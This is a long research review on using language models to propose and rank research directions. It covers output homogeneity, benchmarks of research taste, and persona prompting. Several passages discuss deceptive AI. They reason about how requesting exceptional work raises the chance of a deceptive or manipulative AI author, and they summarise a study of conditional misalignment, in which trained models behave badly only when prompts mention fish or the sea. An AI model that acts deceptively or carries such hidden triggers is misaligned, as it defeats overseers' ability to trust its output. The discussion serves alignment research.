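The laboratory can only choose among directions that somebody proposes, however it connects its requests. Twelve parallel runs are of little use if eleven of them suggest a better detector for planted secrets. This could happen because the field favours that project, or because the model has a narrower range of ideas than the field. The second cause is easier to fix, at least in principle.

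### Why predictions cluster

A perfect predictor would be as varied as the people it predicts. Suppose 60% of researchers would propose a better detector and 1% would propose studying how models come to keep secrets in the first place. The chance that the unusual proposal appears at least once in n runs is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 39% for 50 runs and 95% for 300. Typical proposals dominate, but an operator who is willing to read a lot of them will also find the others.

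Sampling settings can remove this tail. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, and the temperature setting, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities, so odds of 60 to 1 become 3,600 to 1. If this applied to whole directions instead of single words, the unusual proposal would have at most an 8% chance of appearing in 300 runs. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely words.

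Fine-tuning can narrow the output too. If the raters in RLHF slightly prefer one kind of answer, the model gets the most reward by always giving that kind. If Anthropic is right that a fine-tuned model simulates the Assistant, 12 runs may amount to asking the same character for ideas 12 times.

Using models from several developers may not solve this, because developers train on much of the same public text, and some of that text now comes from other models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest shared data and contamination from AI-written text as possible reasons why different models give similar answers. They say the exact causes remain unclear because developers keep training details private.

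### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the maximum similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a social media page.

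These figures overstate how similar the ideas are, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a style. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of answers to the same request scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and style don't explain all of the similarity.

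The critics also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were scattered among rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this could be a failure of imagination or an accurate prediction of what people write. We can't tell which, because the original study collected no human answers.

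*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave standard creativity tests to both 102 people and seven models from different developers. In one test, the subjects listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring 0.71 against 0.70. But two models' answers were more alike than two people's, with an average distance of 0.46 compared with 0.74. Comparing only one-word answers, which removes most differences in writing style, narrowed this gap but did not eliminate it.

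They also compared five models from one family, Meta's Llama, and found that the average distance between their answers was almost the same as between models from different developers (0.441 and 0.445). A laboratory that sends its request to several companies' models may therefore gain very little variety. These were 2024 models answering creativity tests, so the numbers may not hold for research proposals from current models.

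### Variety and value

The laboratory wants to improve its best candidate, and variety helps with that only under certain conditions. It could easily get 1,000 different proposals by pairing random topics with random methods, but nearly all of them would be useless.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary prompt produces directions with an average value of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, while a prompt that asks for unusual directions produces an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. If values follow a bell curve, the best of 100 independent candidates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 62.5 for the ordinary prompt and 70 for the unusual one. The unusual prompt is therefore better if the laboratory can recognise the best candidate. If the laboratory's judgement is no better than chance, the ordinary prompt is better, because the direction it picks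 averages 50 instead of 45.

The candidates also have to be different ideas. If the 100 ordinary proposals are really four ideas in different words, the best is only about one standard deviation above average, or 55.

Measures of similarity between texts can miss this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the poet prompt, a measure of how many dimensions the answers spread across rose from 44 to 120. They also counted ideas, using the effective number

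exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. If four ideas are equally common, this comes to four. It rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did lose ground, falling from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. However, the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled, so even the count of ideas is uncertain.

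### Proposals compared with a field's next papers

Metaphors are very different from research agendas, but Zhong and colleagues tested research proposals directly with their benchmark, IdeaTaste. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (models that learn to predict an environment). For each field, they cut off the literature at the end of 2025, which left between 30,000 and 95,000 papers for the models to search. They then collected the papers published in that field between January and August 2026, which ranged from 1,136 in automated research to 5,188 in machine learning systems.

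An agent had up to 20 steps to search the old literature and write one proposal. Each of the six models wrote 300 proposals per field under each of four conditions, and larger runs and repeats brought the total to more than 90,000. The conditions differed in what the agent knew:

- in the free condition, only that it was a researcher in the field;
- in the topic condition, a topic assigned to it;
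- in the map condition, the field's 100 most common tasks, methods and combinations of the two, with the share of 2025 papers on each;
- in the archive condition, an assigned topic plus the proposals that other agents had written in an earlier round.

The benchmark compares proposals with papers in two ways. For citations, the overlap between a proposal a and a paper h is the number of sources both cite divided by the number either cites:

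J(a, h) = |C(a) ∩ C(h)| / |C(a) ∪ C(h)|.

Let P be the average overlap between each proposal and its closest paper, and R the average overlap between each paper and its closest proposal. Citation matching is 2PR / (P + R). Fifty copies of one realistic proposal would have a high P but a low R, so a high score requires proposals that are realistic and spread across the field.

For ideas, a language model reduces each abstract to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and decides, part by part, whether any of them agrees. Rarer agreements count for more. If a share pᵢ of human papers agree with another human paper on part i, that part has the weight wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ, and the paper's score is

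Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if a proposal matches the part and 0 if none does. In automated research, 19% of papers share a problem with another paper but only 4.5% share an approach, so matching an approach counts for nearly twice as much. Idea matching is the average score over all the papers.

There are also two measures of diversity. Idea diversity is one minus the weighted share of a proposal's parts that also appear in similar proposals from the same set. Citation diversity is Q × S. Q measures how close the proposals come to citing as many sources as an average paper, with no extra credit for citing more. S is the number of distinct sources divided by the total number of citations.

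The human level comes from scoring the 2026 papers against one another. Even papers from the same field rarely match, so this level is only about 12% for ideas. The proposals averaged about 2% on ideas, or 18% of the human level, and reached about 26% of the human level on citations. Memorisation doesn't seem to have helped, because the two models that couldn't have seen the papers in training matched more ideas than the four released in 2026, which might have seen some of them.

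The results for one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in automated research show how little variety had to do with matching. All scores are percentages.

| Condition | Idea matching | Idea diversity | Citation matching | Citation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.2 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Assigned topic | 2.1 | 62.2 | 6.6 | 20.2 |
| Map of the field | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Topic and shared archive | 2.3 | 63.3 | 6.3 | 20.6 |
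| The 2026 papers | 10.5 | 87.5 | 18.5 | 21.7 |

Assigning topics made the ideas almost five times as diverse but no closer to what people later published. The shared archive added almost nothing for this model, though it raised idea diversity from 56% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The map didn't help, giving the worst citation matching in 19 of 24 cases across all models and fields.

Generating more proposals didn't close the gap either. When some sets grew from 300 proposals to as many as the field had papers, up to 17 times more, matching rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level.

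The models matched the problems in human papers much more often than the solutions. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the free condition matched the problem of 2.1% of papers, the approach of 0.3% and the research plan of none. For instance, one human paper adapted a robot's world model to new surroundings by training a small add-on to the network. One of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals for the same problem left the network unchanged and added a memory of past events. Another of its proposals did match the paper's approach, so the model was capable of suggesting it.

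The human level is a demanding comparison because authors in 2026 could read each other's new work, which the agents couldn't, and some papers continued earlier work by the same research group. But the size of the gap and the levelling off suggest that better access to information would not be enough to close the gap.

### Whether the models saw something the field missed

In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals overlapped less with the pre-2026 literature than the human papers did, so they were not simply repeating old work. The low matching scores could, in principle, come from proposals that were ahead of the field, which the benchmark would count as misses.

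To check this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. Half of each group had a match on the other side and half had none. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers gave these average scores:

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39 | 66 | 54 |
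| Proposals that matched no paper | 38 | 61 | 47 |
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50 | 74 | 69 |
| Papers that matched no proposal | 49 | 76 | 72 |

The proposals that matched no paper had the lowest average in every column. Their overall rating was only slightly lower than that of the proposals that matched a paper, and the gap came mostly from lower scores on expected success. Human papers that matched no proposal scored slightly higher on expected success than those that did, so being unusual doesn't explain the proposals' lower scores.

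The comparison between proposals and papers is less reliable. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so many reviewers could probably tell which they were rating. They also read the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. The comparison between matched and unmatched proposals avoids the second problem, but it has only 48 documents on each side.

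The reviewers belong to the research community, so they might underrate directions that it has overlooked. Their ratings therefore can't rule out that a few of the unmatched proposals are excellent. But if the models were generally ahead of their fields, it would be strange for the reviewers' main doubt to be whether the work would succeed.

Most likely, these models fell short of the field's consensus rather than going beyond it. Their proposals seem to follow a separate, narrower consensus. In three of the four conditions, 22% to 27% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's method labels in automated research were for building a benchmark, compared with 7% for the human papers. Operators can't conclude from an unfamiliar proposal that the model has moved beyond conventional ideas, because the proposal may be very conventional for that model.

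The number of human ideas a model matches is also a poor guide to which model to use. Llama 4 Scout matched the most of the six but received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among those that matched the fewest and was rated almost as highly as the human papers. Most of the six were among their developers' smaller or cheaper models, so the best models available might do better. In Kanke's experiments, two stronger models produced most of the non-obvious ideas.

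### Ways to widen the list

Assigning topics has the best evidence, at least for variety. It also fits the human-level limit, because people often work on assigned topics. Zhong and colleagues took their topics from the labels in a public index of research papers and used each one in proportion to how often it appeared on recent papers, which reproduces the field's existing priorities. A laboratory looking for neglected directions could give rare topics more weight, or draw topics at random so that nobody's preferences determine the list. For detecting concealment, it might assign one run to negotiation, another to computer security and a third to how children learn to lie.

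The type of contribution is also worth assigning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every field and condition. Each of the six models rarely proposed theory papers or arguments about what the field should study, though an agenda may depend on such work.

The shared archive is harder to use safely because it shows agents what earlier agents wrote, which is the kind of feedback Hubinger and colleagues warn against. People could instead write a short list of the directions already covered and ask for something else. This keeps some of the archive's benefit without showing agents many finished proposals with no explained origin.

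Maps of crowded areas probably work better outside the agents' prompt. The agents in the experiment saw which directions were popular but weren't told to avoid them, and the list may have drawn their attention to those directions. Operators could instead use the map to pick sparsely studied combinations and assign one to each run. In automated research, the 2026 papers used only 2,871 of the 134,832 possible pairs of task and method, but operators would still have to be selective, since many of the other pairs are unused because they make no sense.

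Operators can also ask directly for unpopular problems. In one of the rewordings they tested, Schaeffer and colleagues told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different one. This made the most common idea less dominant, much as the poet prompt did. A chain of human-level predictions shouldn't copy that wording, because it implies that the author is a language model. The prompt can instead ask what most researchers in the field would propose, and then for a project they would pass over, which still implies a human author. The answer may still be a conventional list, because researchers often write about neglected problems and tend to name the same ones.

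General demands for creativity also help only partly. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promised them $200 for the best score, which closed about 40% of the gap in variety between models and people. Asking for bland and unoriginal answers also increased variety a little, so some of the gain may come from moving away from the default assistant. When a model is used as a predictor, demanding extreme originality also makes it less likely to predict what an ordinary human author would write, which is a reason to keep such requests modest.

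Asking for a list instead of a single answer is an easy way to get more varied proposals. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 answers offered several comparisons, and 26 of the 37 distinct comparisons appeared only in those answers. Once a model has written down the obvious idea, it has to produce a different one for the next line. The operators should then group the proposals by idea before comparing them, so that one popular suggestion in 40 different wordings isn't counted as 40 candidates.

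Varying the author that the predictor imitates makes the most sense in theory. A field's ideas are varied largely because its members have different training and have seen different experiments fail. A predictor could imitate a statistician in one run, an engineer who tests security systems in another and a psychologist who studies deception in a third. The poet prompt and the creativity prompts didn't test this, because each used the same character in every run. The imitated authors can all be ordinary researchers, which avoids the extra problems of asking for an exceptional one.

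## Asking the predictor to imitate exceptional researchers

Varying the imitated author may widen the list of directions, but imitating ordinary researchers produces ordinary judgement. The laboratory would rather have the judgement of someone whose past choices turned out unusually well. If a predictor can imitate such a person, the operators can use the imitation in every request that needs taste, from listing the unknowns to choosing between them. This works only if the request still leads the predictor to imitate a human author, and the imitation captures the person's research judgement as well as their writing style.

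### Ways to ask

There are at least five ways to describe an exceptional researcher to a predictor.

| Request | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | A memo on next year's priorities by a particular prize-winning scientist | Other people write much of the text that uses a famous name |
| A track record | A proposal by someone whose last three projects each started a new line of work | The record may owe a lot to luck |
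| A venue and date | An invited article on open problems in a leading journal, March 2019 | Editors may prefer well-known authors to good judges |
| A group with five years | The final report of 20 strong researchers who spent five years on one question | Few such reports exist, and the work can't plausibly appear overnight |
| A researcher's best days | The notebook of someone who has slept well and is in a good mood | Published research rarely mentions sleep or mood |

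Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an "ARC Technical Report" prompt, which made its request by naming a venue, but they couldn't tell whether it produced the model's best attempt at a solution. They had also tried adding a future date, but dropped that example when further tests left them unsure whether the date had any effect. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these prompts are mainly of historical interest.

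High praise in a prompt can lead the model to predict the wrong kind of document. A title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious book. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that wouldn't accompany a joke, such as detailed technical reviews. Developers could also train the model on text labeled with its date and web address, so that operators can specify the source directly.

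An imitation of a named person might also change its behaviour if it concludes that it is in a simulation. The same paper considers running a company by asking a predictor what Bill Gates would say in an interview. The imitated Gates might work out that somebody was using his answers to run a company and draw that conclusion. An imitated famous scientist who keeps getting oddly specific questions about one laboratory's detector might do the same, so the questions should be ones the real scientist could plausibly receive.

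Asking for a researcher's best days keeps the person the same and improves the circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues hope for "a long string of someone's best research days in a row". If one day in 20 is that good and the days are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. The operators can ask for each day separately, but then the second day can't build on the first without the feedback they are trying to avoid. Conditioning on good sleep and a good mood is safer, since plenty of people sleep well for ten nights running. But the predictor would need to have learned how sleep affects someone's research, and its training data probably contains very little about that.

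### How a demand for quality changes the likely author

Let a be the share of documents that AIs write, x the share of AI documents that are as good as the request demands, and h the same share for human documents. The chance that a document of that quality has an AI author is then

ax / (ax + (1 − a)h).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs write 1% of documents. If the operators ask for work at a standard that one human document in 1,000 and one AI document in 100 meet, AIs wrote about 9% of the documents that meet it. If they raise the standard so that only one human document in a million and one AI document in 1,000 meet it, AIs wrote about 91%.

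The AI share depends on the ratio x/h, however rare the work is. If one human document in a million and one AI document in 100,000 qualify, the AI share is 9% again. Asking for rare work is therefore fairly safe when humans and AIs are about equally unlikely to produce it. These figures include all AIs, even harmless assistants, so the chance of a deceptive author is lower. That chance still rises if deceptive AIs are much more likely than people to write something that good.

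Naming a person changes a instead. Suppose that only one in 10,000 documents with a certain scientist's name and an early enough date has an AI author. If the operators ask for an ordinary memo by her, and an AI using her name would be about as likely to write one as she would be, the AI share stays at one in 10,000. The memo may still be far better than most without the operators asking for high quality, because she is an exceptional researcher. If they demand the one-in-a-million quality from the second example, with the same rates as before, the AI share rises to about 9%. Asking for "her greatest work" therefore removes much of the safety her name provided.

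Asking for a researcher with a certain track record, without naming anyone, is more like asking for quality directly, since an AI could have that record too. Operators could also fine-tune a model to predict a document's score before writing it, and then ask for a particular score. Hubinger and colleagues like this approach because it lets operators ask for no more than the model can reach. They also warn that a careless user could easily ask for a score far above anything in the training data.

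Recent names offer less protection, because many researchers now write with AI help. Developers could instead train a predictor only on text from before some date and ask only for documents dated up to the present. The predictor would then start from whatever probability of a hidden superintelligence seemed reasonable at that date. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this approach without testing it experimentally, and expect it to exclude a good deal of training data and many useful requests. If developers train on recent text anyway and ask for a document from an alternative past, the model may infer that the document is fiction or that an AI has tampered with the past.

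An early date also creates a problem for the laboratory's own question, because a scientist writing in 2015 has never seen a modern language model, let alone one that conceals something. The operators could describe one in the request, but it would be very hard to explain how a detailed description of a 2026 model existed in 2015.

### What a research record leaves out

A scientist may consider 30 problems before choosing a good one. She then writes a paper about only that one, explaining her choice after the work has succeeded. A predictor that has read all her papers may learn to write a convincing case for a problem without learning how she rejected the other 29.

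Test designers have to fill the same gap. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares writing choices in a paper, such as which result to present as the headline, with plausible alternatives. But the author may never have considered an alternative that somebody else made up afterwards. People do leave some record of the ideas they reject, in reviews, talks and arguments with colleagues. A good predictor could also notice which popular problems a researcher never worked on, though it would have to guess why.

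Fame is also weak evidence of judgement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 researchers have excellent judgement and a 20% chance of a famous result, while the other 900 have a 5% chance. On average, 20 of the first group and 45 of the second become famous, so 31% of famous researchers have excellent judgement. Requiring two independent successes raises this to 64%, so it makes sense for the operators to ask for a track record. In practice, the second success is rarely independent, because the first brings money and good students. If a researcher was lucky, a predictor that knows their work very well will reproduce their ordinary judgement.

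A predictor that has little information about someone fills in whatever is typical. Hubinger and colleagues use Evan Hubinger as an example. If a model has little information about him and reads that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, although he grew up in the Bay Area. If little has been written about a distinguished researcher, the model would probably replace their unusual opinions with the field's usual ones, and the laboratory would get the consensus view under that researcher's name.

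Asking the predictor to imitate an exceptional researcher can't add information it doesn't have. If nobody has tested detectors on natural secrets, imitating a Nobel laureate won't supply the result. At best, the imitation helps the predictor make better use of information it already has.

### Generic expert personas

The simplest version of the idea is to tell a model that it is an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tried 12 personas on six models, eight of them experts matched to particular kinds of task. Every version of the expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, though the shortest version lowered it least. On MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, long expert personas helped in five of eight categories, including reasoning and science.

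The paper's explanation is that extra instructions can interfere with recalling facts the model learned in pre-training. Choosing a research direction requires both accurate facts about earlier work and good open-ended reasoning, so a persona could make a proposal more persuasive but less accurate. The MMLU results fail to meet the sensible minimum standard proposed in *Principled Personas* (2025), that a persona with relevant expertise should do no worse than no persona.

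*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which telling a model to "act as a scientist" significantly raised its originality on creativity tests. But a high originality score doesn't show that the model can tell which of its original ideas are worth a year's work. This kind of persona also describes only a type of person. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) uses more detailed researcher profiles, but warns that even these may not represent any particular real researcher.

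### Imitating particular researchers

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) tested whether models can apply a real researcher's way of thinking to a new topic. The benchmark covers 217 AI researchers, and the main experiments used 100 prominent ones. Gu, Liu and colleagues collected each researcher's first-author papers, grouped them by topic and held back the most recent topic, typically about two years newer than the rest. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from the papers' introductions. Models then had to produce this reasoning for the held-back papers.

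Another model scored how closely each answer matched what the researcher had written, from 1 to 5.

| Model | No papers supplied | Someone else's papers | The researcher's papers on earlier topics | The researcher's papers on the new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.22 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Qwen 3 | 3.41 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 3.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 3.59 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 3.62 | 3.72 |

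Every model did better when given the researcher's own earlier papers than when given a stranger's, which Gu, Liu and colleagues take as evidence that models respond to individual habits. But every model did slightly better still with no papers, so on this measure the comparison mostly shows that the wrong person's papers are a distraction.

Earlier papers did make all four models slightly better at avoiding approaches that the researcher had criticised, which matters for taste. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 points. So a researcher's papers show some of what they reject, and models can pick it up.

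Three senior PhD students also rated the answers, 100 for each set-up. When GPT-5.1 was given the researcher's earlier papers, the raters judged 51% of its answers to be simple imitation of past work and 2% to be a successful transfer of the researcher's thinking. For a large Qwen 3 model, the figures were 58% and 0%. With papers on the new topic, the success rates rose only to 4% and 1%. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, and these models are no longer the strongest available, but the success rates would have to be much higher to be useful.

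Further training helped little. Training a separate model on each researcher mostly improved the match in wording. Training one model on all the researchers together brought the wording closer still, but most of its scores for reasoning like the researcher fell. Prompts based on theories of human thinking did better. They raised Qwen 3's score for sharing the researcher's basic assumptions to 4.01, from 3.51 with the earlier papers alone.

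All of these scores measure how closely the predictor imitates the researcher, but none measures whether the researcher's choice was good. An exceptional researcher who moves into a new field may choose badly there, and a faithful imitation would too.

### Learning taste from ratings

If papers leave out the rejected options, the laboratory can ask a living researcher to rate a set of options that includes bad ones. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIGER* with two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, on a scale from −2 to 2. The team then trained a model on each person's ratings and tested it on requests it hadn't seen.

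Each model was trained on one researcher's ratings, and the two models put 76.6% and 80.0% of idea pairs in the order that researcher preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on the other researcher's ratings did nearly as well, at 74.7% and 74.6%. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both researchers, and only two to five percentage points were individual. This is encouraging if the laboratory wants generally sensible preferences, but less so if it wants to imitate what is distinctive about one exceptional researcher.

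The team then used each taste model as the reward for training a small model to propose ideas. The two researchers compared its ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. One preferred the personalised ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten, so these results are weak.

The training also showed how imitating taste can go wrong. In one version, the target was another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. When the team removed separate checks for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, the small model was trained mainly to score well on the predictor of Terra's taste. Terra itself then preferred the ideas from the version that kept all the checks in 69 of 76 comparisons. Training hard against a model of someone's taste can evidently produce ideas that the person dislikes. A chain should therefore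 use such a model to compare a limited number of human-level proposals, and avoid training its predictor to maximise the model's score.

Nobody has carried out the proposed studies, and the raters were not selected for exceptional judgement. The method would still be practical for a living exceptional researcher who is willing to rate ideas. At three minutes per idea, 2,000 ratings would take 100 hours, and the laboratory could then consult the resulting predictor far more often than it could consult the researcher.

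### Predicting the rest of a good paper

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026) took four recent alignment papers that its author considered tasteful, kept each one's main finding and hid the follow-up experiments. Seven models tried to guess the hidden experiments, with between 4 and 64 proposals each. The prompt described the model as an expert in machine learning safety and instructed it to think like the alignment paper's authors. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted a proposal as a match only if it made essentially the same experimental change, regardless of the predicted result.

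With 64 proposals each, the models together found all 8 hidden claims in one paper, 10 of 12 in another, 7 of 9 in a third, and 2 of 7 in the fourth, *Conditional Misalignment*. The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers, though results varied a lot between runs.

The hard paper trained models on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. The trained models passed a standard safety test but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The seven predictor models sensibly proposed changing the proportions of the mixture and checking whether more safety training removes the problem, and the paper did both. The other five claims concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves well without that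 instruction. None of the predictors made this connection. When the experimenter revealed one of the five claims to three of them, they found the most closely related experiment in about a quarter of runs, but never found the two deepest ones in 35 runs.

This matches the worry about consensus directions. The models could list the checks any careful reviewer would request, but they missed a connection that led the work in a less obvious direction. But this is only one paper, and the prompt asked for controls and follow-ups to the stated finding, which may have discouraged ideas further from it. Some of the unmatched ideas were also good. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the data so that the fish recipes were safe and the others poisonous, and the study's author described such proposals as fine, interesting extensions.

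A commenter pointed out that the study had claimed two models remembered a paper published after their training data ended. The author agreed that the original check was poor and ran a new one, asking each model to name a paper's authors from its title. No model named any author of the disputed paper. The two agreed that memory probably hadn't affected the results, and the commenter was more concerned about the small number of papers and about prompts that didn't get the models' best work.

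In the new check, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of *Conditional Misalignment*'s five authors from the title alone, probably because much of the same team had written a well-known earlier paper. Yet the models predicted this paper's experiments less well than any other paper's. Recognizing whose work a paper resembles seems to be much easier than predicting what those researchers would do next, which imitating them would require.

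The study used the same expert prompt throughout, so it can't show whether naming the authors would have helped. None of these studies directly tests whether asking a model to imitate an exceptional researcher leads it to choose better directions. An experimenter could start with the autocomplete set-up and give a model the same hidden-experiment papers with no persona, a generic expert, the real authors' names, and the names of equally famous researchers. If the real names worked better than the other famous names, the model would have learned something about how those particular researchers choose experiments. To find out whether those researchers choose well, the experimenter would also have to include papers whose authors made poor choices.

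## Ranking directions by predicting what experts would prefer

Once the laboratory has a list of candidate directions, it has to decide which are best. A project may take years to produce results, but an experienced researcher can give an opinion on a proposal in minutes. The operators could therefore show the predictor two proposals and ask which one such a researcher would prefer. This requires only a human-level prediction, and the answer can be a single letter, which gives a manipulative author little opportunity to influence the operators.

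Ranking directions by predicting which ones experts would prefer helps only if models can make those predictions and experts tend to prefer the better projects. Current models predict these preferences poorly, partly because experts disagree so much that there is often no shared preference to predict.

### Getting researchers to agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for four-month projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each group of three proposals, scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

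The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Those two took no part in the discussion, so a researcher couldn't raise the agreement rate just by persuading a partner.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
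| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and counting only confident judgements from before the discussion raised it slightly, to 59%. Confident judgements made after discussion matched 68% of the time. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and the rise from 59% could easily be chance. Agreement rose for all seven researchers who still had confident judgements after discussion, but four of them had fewer than five comparisons each.

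To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs, most of them comparing proposals for different questions.

Baig and colleagues estimated expert performance by taking a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. The higher-scoring proposal was the preferred one 77% of the time, or about 70% without the four most common proposals. On the 50 pairs of proposals where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

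### How well models predict the preferences

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The average was 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking means little. If 19 models had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The test predates some stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

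Fable 5's result may not have been just luck, since its accuracy rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. When the model had to score each proposal separately, its accuracy also rose with effort, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with more reasoning in both set-ups. But a 12-point rise is only 11 more pairs ranked correctly, and both set-ups used the same pairs.

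The researchers and the models were both told to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question, but the models often did not follow this instruction. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69% of the pairs from different questions right but only 31% of those from the same question. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

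There were only 18 such pairs, but they most resemble the laboratory's own choice, because it would usually compare several answers to one question, such as how to detect concealment. The operators can at least leave the question out of the request, which takes no extra work.

Models were also sensitive to which proposal came first. Swapping the order changed the most affected model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, but Fable 5's by only about four, roughly as much as when it answered the same request twice. *Ideation Arena* (2026) found a similar spread. Ten of its 11 AI judges gave consistent answers in 71% to 93% of comparisons when the order changed, but the other did so in only 45%. Operators can ask in both orders and average the answers, as Baig and colleagues did, but a judge whose answers depend heavily on order probably isn't responding much to the content.

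Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' own preferences closely followed their views on importance, but those views did little to predict the researchers' preferences. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel, yet the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own preferences. A laboratory might therefore predict expert preferences better by asking models which proposal is more novel than by asking them which is better. This pattern was found after the fact in 92 pairs, so a laboratory should test it on new proposals before relying on it.

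Showing models examples of the researchers' past ratings had mixed effects. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher had liked before.

On LessWrong, a commenter objected that *TASTE* made an unfair comparison, because the researchers had a discussion and the models didn't. One of its authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but argued that a good reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time at least as well as a staged debate. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had used little computation and no web search. Both criticisms seem right. The 60% and the 77% compare quick opinions, so neither measures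 how well a careful judge could do.

### Predicting the authors' next direction

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, from the research group Lossfunk, uses what authors say they would do next instead of collecting ratings. Its 80 comparisons draw on 19 machine learning papers. Each comparison gives a model a paper's goal and main results, then two possible next directions. The paper's authors recommended one, and the other comes from a similar paper.

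Eight models compared each pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, the choice depended on the order. Random guessing would pick the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs, so even 45% is above chance. Counting each order separately gives a pairwise accuracy of about 55% for Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest, and 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest.

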